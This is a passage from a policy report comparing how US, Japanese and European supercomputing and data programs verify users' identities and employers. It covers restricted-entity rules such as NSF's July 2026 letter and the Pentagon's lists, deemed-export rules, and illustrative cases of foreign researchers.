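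NIH's country-based rule is much easier to apply than the ACCESS rule against anyone "associated with" a listed institution, because a repository needs to know only which country an institution is in. But the NIH rule excludes every hospital and university in six countries, however harmless, and does not cover institutions on the Entity List in other countries.

The notice doesn't settle what happens to someone employed by a Chinese university who is spending a year in an American laboratory. The visitor couldn't apply for data as a permanent employee of the American university, but the host professor might list the visitor as a supervised member of staff. The login would not reveal the Chinese employer. Under NIH's *Security Requirements FAQs*, a university sends the user's name, email address, organization and identifiers, a record of two-factor login and a grade for identity proofing,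 but not a second employer.

### What carries over to computing

NIH's system is stricter than the one ACCESS uses for most of its users, but the two have enough in common to compare.

| | NIH controlled data | ACCESS computing |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Permanent employees at about professor level | US-based researchers and educators, including graduate students |
| Who vouches for people | The applicant and a signing official | The project leader; under the 2026 plan, ACCESS staff also verify international users |
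| Renewal | Every 12 months, for everyone who applied | Every year for international users, under the 2026 plan |
| Who can lose access | The researcher or the whole institution | The people who broke the rules |

The signing official would be the most valuable addition. An ACCESS project leader who wants a collaborator's help has a reason not to ask awkward questions, and may not know what to ask. An official in the research office has less at stake in any one project and can consult export-control staff. But an official who signs hundreds of forms a month may not read them, so a second signature helps only if the official has records to check.

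Yearly renewal would also work for computing. Because of NIH, Washington University in St. Louis planned to give all users of its research computing services a yearly security attestation and training by June 30, 2026, including those who don't handle NIH data (Research Infrastructure Services' *Stay Informed & Inspired*). Asking everyone is simpler for a center than working out who has used a controlled dataset. The attestation reminds honest users of the rules, but it doesn't verify anyone's identity or employer.

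NIH requires independent reviews of its repositories' security and detailed logs of logins and downloads. A supercomputing center that copied these reviews would learn a lot about its own security. It would learn little about the universities it relies on, because the reviews don't test whether signing officials looked anything up before they attested.

The biggest difference is that NIH's controlled data comes with limits on its purpose, while computing time has none built in. The NIH committee can compare a research plan with a dataset's limits, such as a rule that researchers may use it only to study cancer. If the geneticist later publishes a paper on ancestry, the violation is fairly easy to spot. An ordinary computing account, like the airflow program on a gateway, can serve a harmless project or a weapon, and the center may see only that a job has run. The center could require a new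 request for every new question, but researchers often try several ideas in a week.

NIH (2025) does not apply its repository standards to cloud workspaces that store data only temporarily, but researchers who use these workspaces must still protect the data.

A computing center can cut off a user's access more completely than NIH can. Closing an account stops the user from running anything more at that center, whereas NIH has to trust researchers to destroy their copies of a dataset after it revokes access.

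### When a provider can rely on a university

NIH's experience and the failure of Bronze and Silver suggest several conditions for delegated verification of compute users:

- The university grades its identity check for each person and keeps a record of what staff checked and when.
- It records each visitor's home employer and compares it with the restricted-party lists. No NIST level or REFEDS claim covers this.
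- It reports a departure within a fixed time of the person's last day, however late the personnel office updates its records.
- An official other than the project leader signs for the users.
- The provider sets a date after which it will refuse logins without the required grade. Universities had little reason to earn Silver because almost nobody asked for it.
- The provider checks some of the university's records and can penalize the university if they are wrong.

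Suspending a whole university over one careless department could cut off thousands of people, so a provider might never do it. The provider could more credibly threaten to check every new user from that university directly, at the university's expense, until its records improved.

The provider also has to choose which records to check. Suppose it picks 60 at random from the 3,000 users at the invented university in the first section. If 5 percent of the university's records are wrong, the provider has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error. But if the only problem is one visitor from a barred institute, the sample has a 2 percent chance of including that visitor. The provider would do better to check all 120 visitors and sample everyone else. Checking the visitors would take about 40 hours at Commerce's estimate of 20 minutes each.

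## Foreign students and visiting scholars on US campuses and in national laboratories

A visiting scholar can count as an ordinary American user under one rule and be barred under another, because the rules depend on different facts. The most important are the person's citizenship, current location, employer and source of funding. A phrase like "Chinese researcher" can refer to any of these.

### Four people and four facts

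This table lists invented people with real employers. Beihang University is on the Entity List. In July 2026 the Pentagon added Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong to its 1286 list, which ACCESS also uses.

| Person | Citizenship | Location | Employer | Who pays for the research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral student enrolled in Illinois | China | Illinois | University of Illinois | NSF, through her adviser's grant |
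| Visiting engineer | China | Illinois | Beihang University | Beihang |
| American chemist | United States | Shanghai | Fudan University | Fudan |
| Illinois graduate who has gone home | China | Shanghai | Shanghai Jiao Tong University | Shanghai Jiao Tong |

The deemed-export rule depends mainly on citizenship, so it covers the student and the visitor. Commerce's 2024 proposal for cloud companies would have counted everyone in the United States, and every American abroad, as a US person, so only the graduate would have been foreign. ACCESS classifies users by home institution, so the student is a domestic user and the other three are international. ACCESS should also refuse those three, because their employers are on its lists.

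ACCESS therefore accepts a Chinese citizen and refuses an American. This makes sense if the worry is that a listed university will direct its employees' work or claim their results, but less sense if the worry is that the Chinese government will pressure its citizens wherever they are. People who want tighter limits on Chinese students often cite China's 2017 intelligence law, which requires citizens and organizations to support the state's intelligence work. But a rule based on that law would cover every Chinese student in the United States, almost none of whom have any tie to a weapons program.

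Funding gets the least attention. If a Chinese government scholarship paid for the student's degree, her ACCESS profile would not show it. Her university would know, because it has to record how she is paying for her studies before she can apply for a visa.

### Visitors and graduates with American addresses

ACCESS would probably classify the student and the chemist correctly but misclassify the visitor and the graduate. The visitor has an Illinois account during his stay, and the graduate has kept an Illinois email address, so both can name the University of Illinois as their institution and pass the email test.

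The program's executive council knew of both problems in March 2026, but its working definition of an international user may make the visitor's case worse. According to ACCESS, the council defined such users as "exclusively international", which seems to mean people with no American affiliation. An engineer with a one-year appointment in Illinois would then count as a domestic user, even though Beihang still pays his salary.

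ACCESS may not notice that the graduate has moved until her project comes up for renewal. Shelley Knuth of the support team warned the council that checking email addresses once a year would not fix the problem.

ACCESS could find many of these people in its own records. Since fall 2025, users have had to state their country of residence, so staff could search for anyone who names an American institution but lists a foreign country of residence. The search would take very little work, though it would also flag students on fieldwork and staff at the overseas campuses of American universities, and it would miss graduates who never updated their profiles.

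A campus login is better evidence of current affiliation than an email address, because the university can label a person "alum" in the data it sends at login. Visiting scholars are harder to identify. The simplest way to find them is to ask each user to list every current employer and the end date of any temporary appointment. Some people would lie, but others leave out a home employer only because the form has room for one.

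### When using a computer releases controlled technology

A deemed export counts as an export to the foreign person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. US permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum don't count as foreign persons.

A release requires the person to learn something, whether through a conversation, a document or an inspection of equipment that reveals how it works. When Commerce rewrote the definition in 2016, it explained that theoretical access is not enough. If a controlled file sits in a shared folder that the Chinese student could open but never does, nobody has released it to her. But a university would struggle to prove that she never opened it, so it has good reason to lock the folder.

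The table shows how these rules apply to things the student might do on a cluster in Illinois, assuming she is not a permanent resident.

| What she does | Is there a release? |
|---|---|
| Runs her own climate model on chips that need a license for export to China | No |
| Runs a compiled copy of controlled simulation software | Usually not, because the rule covers source code but not compiled programs |
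| Reads the unpublished source code of that software | Yes |
| Reads an ordinary user guide for the machine | Usually not |
| Studies unpublished plans for making the chips | Yes, if the plans contain controlled technology |
| Works with source code that anyone can download | No, with a few exceptions |

If a release occurs, the university may need a license, depending on the technology and the student's country. Most ordinary computing involves no release. A powerful chip is a controlled item, but running a job on it teaches the student almost nothing about how to build one.

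The license requirement for Beihang extends to its employees, so a university might need a license to give the Beihang visitor unpublished technology that it could share freely with the student.

The rules also change when someone leaves the country. If the student downloads controlled code while in Beijing for the summer, that is an ordinary export, but merely logging in and running her climate model is not.

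The deemed-export rule is a poor guide to who should have an account, because it restricts who may see particular files, and the computer center rarely knows what is in its users' files. The National Laboratory of the Rockies, an Energy Department laboratory in Colorado, addresses this problem in its *Appropriate Use Policy*, which requires written approval before anyone stores export-controlled software or data on its supercomputers.

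### What a visa establishes and who can see it

Several people check a Chinese student's identity before she logs in to a supercomputer. She must be admitted to a certified school before she can apply for a student visa. The school enters her name, birth date, citizenship, course of study and funding in SEVIS, the government's database of foreign students and exchange visitors. A consular officer then examines her passport and normally interviews and fingerprints her. After she arrives, the school must confirm her enrollment and report her if she drops out.

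This is stronger identity proofing than ACCESS requires for any user. It also comes with a continuing check on her affiliation, which a passport scan at a cloud company would not provide.

The visitor goes through a similar process. His host university records his funding and the place where he will work, and the visa application asks for his current employer. If he answered honestly, the State Department knows about Beihang. The university's international office probably does too, from his CV or his funding letter.

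School officials and government agencies can search SEVIS, but the operator of a supercomputer at another institution cannot. A campus login includes no visa information, so at best the operator learns that the university identifies the user as a student.

A computing center that knows about a user's visa could still mistake it for permission to use the center's computers. Consular officers decide whether someone may enter the country under immigration law, not whether that person may use an NSF-funded computer. For some skilled workers, such as those on H-1B visas, the employer must state in the visa petition whether it needs an export license to share technology with them. The forms for students and exchange visitors have no equivalent question.

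Visa checks also don't cover people who stay abroad. Neither the American chemist nor the graduate in Shanghai needs a visa to log in. So the government's best identity records cover foreigners on campus, whose professors can see them every week, but not the remote collaborators whom professors know least.

Universities could close part of this gap by screening each visitor's home employer and adding the result and the date to the login. The center would get the information it needs while the visitor's file stayed on campus.

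### NSF's letter of July 8, 2026

In July 2026 NSF announced in a letter, *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, that it would stop funding research with listed institutions ("restricted entities"), whatever computers the researchers use. It plans to bar organizations from using NSF money for research in collaboration with a restricted entity or its employees. It also plans to bar senior and key personnel, roughly the researchers named in a proposal, from holding a position with such an entity, taking research money from it or working with its employees on the NSF-funded project.

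The letter uses 12 lists, according to Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists*. ACCESS named five in its October 2025 notice. The 12 come from the Departments of Defense (now also called the Department of War), Commerce, Treasury, State and Homeland Security, as well as the customs agency and the Federal Communications Commission. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) cautions its researchers that these lists are based on different laws and serve different purposes.

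Applied to the four people, the letter would have these effects:

- **The student** can keep working on her adviser's grant. Her citizenship doesn't matter, and she works for the University of Illinois.
- **The visitor** cannot work on it, because he is a Beihang employee.
- **The chemist** cannot work on it either, though she is American.
- **The graduate** has to leave the project, even if she started it as a student. University of Rochester's *NSF Policy Restricting Collaborations with Certain Foreign Entities* warns professors about exactly this case.

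The letter mentions employees of listed institutions but not their students. Commerce's export rule makes the same distinction, whereas ACCESS's phrase "associated with" seems to cover both groups. A Beihang student who is not employed there might therefore be able to join an NSF-funded project but not use an NSF-funded supercomputer for it.

According to the University of Rochester, the policy covers positions held by senior personnel even if they are part-time or voluntary. A professor in Ohio with an honorary chair at Fudan would therefore have to give up either the chair or the NSF grant.

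NSF intends to enforce all this through certification. When a university submits a proposal, its senior personnel and an official who can legally bind it must both certify that they comply. The university must also find and fix any problems before it spends NSF's money. The law firm Steptoe says a false certification could bring liability under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover damages from those who knowingly make false claims for its money. "Knowingly" includes recklessly, so signing without checking also risks liability.

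This gives universities a much stronger reason to check collaborators than ACCESS gives project leaders, who risk losing their accounts. The sums can be large. NSF gave the University of Kentucky $37.3 million in fiscal 2026, according to the university's *Forthcoming NSF Research Security Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*. But universities would certify when they apply, often long before a visitor arrives. Steptoe thinks NSF might ask for further certifications during a grant, though the letter doesn't mention any.

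The letter also doesn't define "collaboration". Steptoe advises universities to review joint papers, shared data and visiting scholars. Kevin Wozniak of COGR, an association that tracks federal research rules for universities, told *Science* that sharing authorship doesn't necessarily mean collaborating, but NIH treats it as one factor, according to a Chinese retelling of the report, 观察者网's *美国科研新规损人不利己，几乎要全面禁止与中国科学家合作* (2026). Running someone's jobs on a supercomputer would presumably count as collaboration. Answering a question about how to compile a program probably shouldn't, but a cautious research office might decide it does.

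### What changed in October

NSF may not have brought the ban fully into force in October. The July letter gives no exact date, but ties the ban to new guidance for NSF grants, or to a separate policy on contracts, expected in fiscal 2027. That fiscal year began on October 1, 2026, which universities and the ACCESS council both took as the ban's likely start date.

The guidance then became part of a larger dispute over grant rules that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had proposed for all federal agencies and hoped to finish by October 1. On September 2, President Trump signed a spending law that bars OMB from finalizing the rules through December 11, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (van Deelen, 2026) reports that in November NSF dropped, for now, its plan to align its grantmaking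 with OMB's proposal.

Neither event cancels the ban on restricted entities, which was NSF's own policy. But NSF does not appear to have announced a new start date, and a researcher who reads only the July letter cannot tell whether the ban is now binding.

Washburn (2026), in *DoD, NSF update policies on restricted entities*, told researchers at the University of Nebraska on September 2 that NSF was already applying the restrictions in some proposal and award reviews. A professor could lose a grant over a collaborator at Fudan while the formal rule was still pending. The delay in the formal rule matters less for ACCESS users, because the program already bars people associated with institutions on several of the same lists.

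### The Pentagon's longer list

In late July the Pentagon published an update to its 1286 list. The list now names 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran, according to ExecutiveGov. Earlier versions concentrated on universities with ties to military research. The new one includes Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong, which China Daily's *Pentagon list threatens US science edge* (2026) describes as leading comprehensive universities. (The newspaper belongs to the Chinese state.)

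Since fiscal 2026 the Pentagon has been barred from funding fundamental research in collaboration with a listed institution. According to China Daily, the restrictions also cover sharing equipment and co-writing papers.

In June the Pentagon also added about 188 entities to its 1260H list of Chinese military companies, according to Michigan State University's *Updated DoD/DoW §1260H List*. According to the Association of American Universities (AAU), a fiscal 2025 law extended the definition of a Chinese military company to include entities with research partnerships with Chinese institutions, and the next year's law required the Pentagon to consider adding companies on the 1260H list to other restriction lists.

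ACCESS uses both lists, so both updates changed who may use its computers without any decision by ACCESS. If staff approved the American chemist at Fudan in June and she became ineligible in July, staff who rely on annual recertification might not notice until the following June.

### The arguments over the bans

Supporters say the government should not pay for research with institutions it has already identified as threats. Quaggin (2026) reported in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* that Representative John Moolenaar called NSF's policy "commendable and commonsense" and urged every agency to copy it. NSF itself said that no safeguards could sufficiently reduce the risk of working with these institutions. It also hoped to save universities work by using the same approach as the Pentagon.

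The second point is somewhat persuasive. A professor can check a name against a list in a minute, while arguing over whether a particular project is too risky can take months. A list also gives officials less discretion to treat one Chinese colleague with more suspicion than another.

NSF had taken a different view two years earlier. *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists* (Mervis, 2026) reports that Rebecca Keiser, then NSF's head of research security and now its chief of staff, introduced a system for weighing the risks of each proposal and warned against becoming "fixated on achieving zero risk". NSF's July letter included no evidence that the earlier system had failed.

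Critics also object to the lists themselves. *正听丨NSF涉华实体禁令严重损害中美科技合作* (胡, 2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, argues that NSF is using lists for purposes their makers never intended. According to the commentary, the 1260H list is meant to keep companies out of the American military's supply chain, and the Entity List doesn't restrict published basic research. The writer has an obvious interest in the outcome, but this description of the lists is broadly right, and UCSF gives its own staff a similar caution. The policy may still be justified, because NSF is entitled to decide whom it funds, and an institution that is too risky to sell chips to may also be too risky to lend a supercomputer to. But NSF should explain why each list it uses is relevant to research, which is not obvious for a list about telecommunications equipment.

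Others doubt that the policy has a clear aim. Fred Teng, who runs the America China Public Affairs Institute, asked whether Washington wants to prevent military uses, slow down Chinese science or simply reduce contact, according to China Daily. A computing center trying to prevent military uses would watch airflow and weapons-related simulations closely and ignore research on evolutionary trees, while one trying to slow down Chinese science would refuse both. The present rules bar both, though NSF justifies them on grounds of national security and foreign policy.

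The lists also leave gaps. Mervis noted that Tsinghua University was missing from them in July, even though the ban covers nearly all Chinese research institutions. Its omission is surprising if the concern is scientific strength that the Chinese military could use. OMB's proposal would have closed the gap by covering every institution in a country of concern, as NIH already does for its patient data.

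### Vetting by Energy Department laboratories

The Energy Department's national laboratories check foreign nationals themselves rather than leaving this to a professor at another institution. Department Order 142.3B governs foreign nationals' access for unclassified work, and each laboratory writes its own procedures to comply.

At Berkeley Lab in California, which runs the NERSC supercomputing center, a foreigner who comes on site needs a host. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Hosting Foreign National Assignees, Users and Visitors* (2025) requires the host to be a career employee who understands the work well enough to judge how sensitive it is. The process goes roughly like this:

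1. The foreigner gives the host accurate information about identity, citizenship, immigration status and background.
2. The foreigner provides immigration documents before the start date and completes the laboratory's onboarding and badging.
3. The host takes a course on hosting foreigners and makes sure that the visitor completes security training.
4. The host, or a named substitute, stays on site whenever the foreigner is there.
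5. At the end, the host makes sure that the foreigner returns the badge and keys.

A host may have at most 30 foreign affiliates at once. For scientists who come to use the laboratory's facilities, the limit is ten per supervising host. Staff check the numbers every month.

This is real vouching because the host works for the institution that owns the equipment, knows the science and answers for a limited number of people. An ACCESS project leader may know the science just as well, but nobody trains project leaders in security or limits how many people each can vouch for.

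However, a remote computing program could hardly copy the system. At ten people per host, ACCESS would need at least 70 hosts for its 700 or more international users, and a host couldn't supervise a user in Brazil in person. Berkeley Lab's hosting policy doesn't cover remote accounts and sets no deadline for approvals. Texas A&M's 20-day review of some visiting scholars gives a rough idea of how long such checks can take.

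Citizenship matters much more at these laboratories than at ACCESS. Berkeley Lab counts even permanent residents as foreign nationals, though export law treats them like Americans. The Energy Department keeps an internal list of sensitive countries that receive extra consideration during review, and in early 2025 it added South Korea, an American ally. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2025 barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from nonpublic areas of the nuclear weapons laboratories unless they receive a waiver.

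NLR's supercomputers are far more open. The laboratory generally permits foreign nationals to use them, from the United States or abroad. It excludes people and companies on the Treasury's sanctions list, along with citizens of Cuba, Iran, Syria, Sudan and North Korea and anyone physically in those countries or in Crimea. Some of these exclusions are stricter than current sanctions require, since the United States lifted most of its economic sanctions on Sudan in 2017 and on Syria in 2025.

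| | Berkeley Lab, on site | NLR supercomputers | ACCESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that matter most | Citizenship and country of birth | Citizenship, location and sanctions | Home institution |
| Who answers for the user | A host employed by the laboratory | The project leader | The project leader, with ACCESS staff for international users |
| What the policy limits | Foreigners per host | Certain nationalities and locations | People associated with listed institutions |
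| Regular checks | Monthly audits of hosts | Yearly renewal of the user agreement | Yearly recertification of international users, under the 2026 plan |

Someone barred from NLR may be allowed to use ACCESS, and vice versa. An Iranian citizen studying for a doctorate in Ohio cannot use NLR's machines, however long she has lived there, but ACCESS's affiliation rules probably don't exclude her. The Beihang visitor cannot use ACCESS, but he could apparently get an NLR account as long as he broke no export rule, because NLR's policy doesn't mention the Entity List. NLR staff might still stop him for reasons the policy doesn't state.

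Neither answer seems to fit the risk. The student has no tie to any barred institution, and the visitor works for one with close links to China's defense industry. Asking about employers would improve NLR's rule, and NLR could ask at its existing yearly renewal.

### Discrimination, privacy and the loss of talent

Rules based on citizenship affect many harmless people to reach a few dangerous ones. Rules based on birthplace go further, because they also affect people who are now citizens of other countries. Berkeley Lab does not allow foreign nationals born in a country that the United States considers a state sponsor of terrorism to host other foreigners. A Canadian citizen who left Iran as a baby therefore cannot host a colleague from France, even though her birthplace is beyond her control and is weak evidence of her loyalties today.

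Employer-based rules are fairer in this respect, because they treat an American at Fudan and a Chinese citizen at Fudan alike. They can still burden some groups more than others. About a fifth of people in China have the surname Wang, Li or Zhang, and writing names in the Latin alphabet makes different names look identical. A computer search for a listed person will therefore flag far more innocent Chinese applicants than, say, Finnish ones. If staff take two weeks to clear each false match, Chinese users will wait longer even though the rule does not consider nationality. ACCESS could measure this by comparing approval times by country, but it has not published those times.

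ACCESS's collection of citizenship data is hard to justify on privacy grounds, because its definition of an international user doesn't depend on citizenship. NLR has more reason to ask, since its rule does. NLR also tells users to expect no privacy on its machines and reserves the right to share what it monitors with foreign law enforcement as well as American agencies. A student who has criticized her home government might hesitate to accept those terms.

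Limited evidence suggests that these rules drive away talent. 胡 cites a report by the Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favors diplomatic restraint, according to which the number of papers with both American and Chinese authors fell by 20 percent between 2017 and 2024. That period includes the pandemic and years of worsening relations, and it ended before ACCESS's new checks and NSF's letter. Collaboration was therefore already shrinking, and the figure can't be used to measure how much an account form contributed.

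Omar Yaghi, who won the 2025 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, left the University of California, Berkeley, for Tsinghua in 2026. Mervis mentions the move but does not link it to the new rules. Yaghi's former colleagues can still work with him on NSF grants as long as Tsinghua stays off the lists. If the Pentagon adds the university, as Moolenaar asked in October, they will have to stop.

Denis Simon, a researcher at the Quincy Institute, expects universities to avoid unlisted Chinese partners as well, because a later edition of a list could disrupt a project that was legal when it began, according to China Daily. Some universities have already told faculty to take more care with foreign coauthors and informal exchanges. Such caution is a plausible response to the False Claims Act, since a research office may be investigated for wrongly approving a visitor, while wrongly refusing one would at worst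 annoy a professor.

NSF could reduce that imbalance by defining collaboration narrowly and giving research offices a contact for questions about doubtful cases. It could also let people finish work that was legal when they started it. The graduate in Shanghai might then have 90 days to hand her simulations over to someone in Illinois before she lost her account.

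## Supercomputers in Japan and Europe

The operators of several public supercomputers in Japan and Europe ask users for identity documents, whereas ACCESS does not ask for a passport. Operators in Japan also ask users who employs and pays them, which few of the American checks cover.

### How Japan's national network checks identity

Most large academic supercomputers in Japan belong to a network called HPCI, which includes Fugaku, the flagship machine in Kobe run by the research institute RIKEN, and the supercomputers of several universities. JHPCN's *HPCI資源利用課題申込みガイド* (2025), an application guide for eight university centers in the network, describes a process that still includes a meeting with photo identification.

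Suppose a chemist in Kyoto wants to use one of these machines with nine colleagues:

1. All ten register for an HPCI-ID, a personal number that stays the same when they change jobs. The system rejects Gmail, Hotmail and Yahoo addresses.
2. The chemist enters each colleague's HPCI-ID together with a four-digit code that came with it. The colleague's name then appears on the screen, which helps her avoid adding the wrong person.
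3. The head of her faculty or institute confirms the application online and pledges that the institution will act if she breaks the rules.
4. After the project wins approval, she collects copies of her colleagues' identity documents. She takes them to a nearby center and shows her own photo ID, or does this by video call.
5. The centers issue the accounts, normally within ten business days.

Only the chemist or her deputy has to meet the center's staff. She is responsible for checking the other nine people's identities herself. HPCI therefore delegates most of its identity proofing to project leaders, as ACCESS does, but it tells them what to check and keeps copies of the documents. JHPCN does not specify whether she may check a colleague in Brazil by video.

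According to Kyoto University's *HPCI Face to Face Identity Vetting & HPCI User's Guide*, if a user chooses to verify their identity by video call, a reception desk in Kobe assigns the request to a center, which collects the documents in advance and sets a date for the call.

Kyoto University's staff cards have no photo, so a project leader employed there brings a certificate of employment and an official photo ID. The university asks other project members it employs for only a copy of the certificate. The copy is good evidence that the named employee works there, but it does little to show that the person submitting it is that employee.

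NII's *HPCI Identity Assurance Level (IAL)*, an undated slide from Japan's National Institute of Informatics, rates the network's checks as roughly equal to level 2 of the American identity standard. That rating seems too high for the check on the nine colleagues, because level 2 now requires staff to confirm an applicant's details with a reliable source, while the chemist only has to look at her colleagues' documents. The slide also says it is time to discuss the network's level again.

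### Fugaku's check of every user

Since June 9, 2025, every participant in a Fugaku project has had to pass a "face-to-face" identity check through a website, according to *“Fugaku” Account Issuance Procedures Have Changed* (2025), slides from RIST, the organization that handles applications. Before then, the project leader went through the identity check and submitted the paperwork. RIST says the new check is completed online, so it presumably involves a video call, though the slides don't specify who makes the call.

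A Fugaku user also has to prove their affiliation. RIKEN R-CCS's *On the Handling of Personal Data for Supercomputer "Fugaku" Users and HPCI-ID Holders* (2020), revised in October 2024, lists two documents the center collects: a copy of a driver's license, passport or similar card, and an employee ID, student ID or certificate of enrollment. The second is better evidence of affiliation than the matching email address that ACCESS uses.

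The check remains valid for five years if the user's institution doesn't change. At Commerce's estimate of 20 minutes per customer, that would average four minutes per user per year. But if nobody reports a change of institution, RIKEN could treat a user who has moved as verified until the five years run out.

The new system also keeps accounts open between projects by having each user join a "startup project" that has no computing time. Returning users don't have to start again, but RIKEN has more idle accounts to protect. TACC in Texas, by contrast, shuts off any account unused for 120 days.

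### Who needs a permit in Japan

Japan restricts who may use a supercomputer more tightly than American export law does. According to JHPCN, Japan's foreign exchange and trade law requires a permit from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry for a non-resident to use a supercomputer. People registering for an HPCI-ID therefore declare their nationality, main residence and workplace, and some must also give the date they entered or left Japan.

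Residence is separate from citizenship. A foreigner generally becomes a resident by working at an office in Japan or staying in the country for six months. A Japanese citizen becomes a non-resident by leaving to work at an office abroad or staying abroad for two years.

Some residents also need a permit. The University of Tsukuba's *安全保障貿易管理申請書* (2025), an export-control form for users of its supercomputers, lists three "specific categories":

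- people with an employment or service contract with a foreign government, company or other foreign organization
- people who receive large financial benefits, such as scholarships, from a foreign government
- people who act in Japan on a foreign government's instructions

Anyone in these categories, and any non-resident, submits the form with an institutional ID or certificate of employment. The university's export-control office reviews the form before the ministry decides.

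The first two categories cover facts that American systems often miss. If the university in the previous section were in Tsukuba instead of Illinois, the Chinese doctoral student would be a resident after six months and would need no permit, unless she had a large scholarship from the Chinese government. The visiting engineer would need one however long he had lived in Tsukuba, because Beihang still employs him. The American chemist at Fudan and the graduate who has gone home to Shanghai would need permits as non-residents.

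ACCESS can mistake the engineer for a domestic user, while the Japanese form would catch him only if he disclosed his job at Beihang. Only applicants who declare something are asked for supporting documents, which gives a dishonest applicant a reason to declare nothing.

The permit rule also covers many harmless people. A climate scientist in Brazil needs a permit to use the Tsukuba machine even if her university is not on any watchlist. The rule does not bar foreign users, and RIKEN R-CCS says they may apply for time on Fugaku. But waiting for a permit could easily affect a short project more than the identity check does.

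Individual centers add their own rules. The Institute of Science Tokyo (2024) tells all foreigners except permanent residents to consult its export-control section before they apply to use TSUBAME, a supercomputer in Tokyo. The Chinese student would have to do so even after five years in Japan. The operators of ABCI, a public supercomputer for AI research, review non-residents and people in certain categories every year. They leave ordinary identity checks to the head of each user group, who must tick a box confirming that everyone in the group has shown a photo ID from their employer or works for the institute that owns the machine (ABCI).

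RIKEN R-CCS goes further with Fugaku users, recording whether the user, the people they live with, their institution or their research partners belong to a military organization. It also records the user's past conduct relevant to export control. Asking about research partners makes sense because Fugaku can simulate weapons. Asking about housemates is harder to defend, since a student has little control over a housemate's job, and that job indicates almost nothing about her research.

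RIKEN promises to delete personal information promptly once the information is no longer needed, but it generally keeps Fugaku's logs for ten years after the machine closes. Those logs contain account names and internet addresses. Unless RIKEN also keeps the list of who held which account, investigators may eventually be unable to connect the logs to a person.

### EuroHPC and the MyAccessID login

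EuroHPC, a partnership between the European Union, European countries and industry, helps pay for supercomputers such as LUMI in Finland and Leonardo in Italy. It allocates about half of the computing time on these two machines, and the countries that share the cost allocate the rest. To apply for EuroHPC's share, researchers generally have to work for an organization in the EU or in a country associated with its research programs. Their nationality usually doesn't matter, so a Brazilian postdoc in Bologna can qualify.

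EuroHPC supercomputers were originally set up with separate user systems. The EuroHPC Federation Platform, which began in early 2025, is meant to let people access all of them with their home organization's login (LUMI). Teams that applied for EuroHPC time on LUMI on or after April 15, 2026, already manage their projects through the platform's portal.

LUMI depends on the MyAccessID login service, run by GÉANT, the organization behind Europe's research networks. MyAccessID serves much the same purpose as CILogon in the United States, and it gives each user the same identifier across every connected service. GÉANT is still piloting its own identity verification, so for now MyAccessID mostly passes on the identity information that universities provide.

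### LUMI's reliance on universities

According to LUMI's user documentation, an official who allocates computing time creates each project and invites its leader, who invites the other members. Each person then registers with MyAccessID, preferably through a university login, and must use an institutional email address. Access policies differ among the countries in the LUMI consortium, so applicants in Denmark and the Czech Republic may face different steps.

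According to Puhuri, the Nordic service that manages LUMI's projects and accounts, LUMI's operators planned that from March 2023 universities would send a grade for how well they had checked each user's identity, in addition to the login. The grades come from the REFEDS framework.

Universities were slow to respond. GÉANT's *The journey to knowing your users* (2023), a set of conference slides, reports that half the partners said their national federations supported the scheme, but tracking showed only about 15 percent adoption. Passport checks also don't help if the login system then confuses two people. One user complained of being logged in as somebody else, because the university was sending duplicate identifiers.

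Accounts used for LUMI need the medium grade, according to *Accessing LUMI will require secure identities from institutions*, advice from WAYF, Denmark's login federation. Danish universities can meet this requirement with little work because they may check only the few people who want to use LUMI and mark their records, without re-examining all their staff. At Aalborg University, those people log in with their campus account and then with MitID, Denmark's national electronic identity. The university compares the national identity number from MitID with the one in its own records.

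A user whose country has no such system has fewer choices. MyAccessID was supposed to offer a passport check as an alternative, but LUMI's documentation lists that check as currently unavailable. The documentation also doesn't mention a minimum grade, so it is unclear how strictly LUMI applies the requirement outside Denmark.

### Passports for Roihu and Leonardo

CSC, the Finnish center that hosts LUMI, requires users of Roihu, its national supercomputer, to have medium-grade identity verification. According to CSC's *Strong identification* (October 2026), most people at Finnish universities already have it through their normal login, but visitors and students on open online courses may not.

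Users whose identity grade is too low for Roihu can raise it themselves. They can log in with Finnish online banking or a mobile identity service, or use a phone app that photographs their passport and reads its chip. CSC then records their grade as high, which exceeds Roihu's requirement.

CSC's approach is probably the best model here for identity proofing. CSC accepts the university's check where it is good enough and spends effort only on the people universities know least. But an engineer from a listed university who had a low-grade visitor account in Helsinki could still meet Roihu's identity requirement by scanning his genuine passport.

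Cineca, which operates Leonardo, collects identity documents from all users. ENCCS's *How to login to Leonardo supercomputer* (2023), a guide from a Swedish support center, instructs users to register on Cineca's website and upload an identity card, or a passport if they aren't Italian. They then join a project, request access and set up two-factor login. The guide doesn't mention a university login.

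An uploaded passport scan is weaker evidence of identity than a passport chip read by a phone, because someone who has stolen the scan can upload it too. Cineca could catch this by comparing the passport photo with a live image of the user, but the guide doesn't describe such a step.

Britain's Isambard-AI also accepts university logins through MyAccessID. MyAccessID requires a minimum set of details about each user and checks that none are missing, according to MyAccessID UK. This prevents some of the gaps that CILogon has to work around, but the details can still be wrong.

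| System | Proof required | Who checks | Renewal | Foreign users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fugaku | Identity document, proof of affiliation and a live check for everyone | RIKEN; who conducts the live check is unknown | Every five years, or on changing institution | Declare nationality, residence and military ties; RIKEN reviews export risks |
| HPCI university centers | Identity documents for everyone, and a live check for the leader or deputy | The center checks the leader, who checks the rest | Live check can lapse after a change of name or institution, or a break in use | Non-residents need a ministry permit |
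| LUMI | University login and email address; medium grade for Danish users | The home university | Unknown | Policies vary by country; nationality declaration unknown |
| Roihu | Medium grade from a university, or a passport, bank or mobile check | The home university or an outside service | Unknown | Can use the passport app; nationality rules unknown |
| Leonardo | Uploaded identity card or passport | Unknown, presumably Cineca | Unknown | Must upload a passport; other rules unknown |
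| Isambard-AI | University login; other documents unknown | The home university | Unknown | Unknown |

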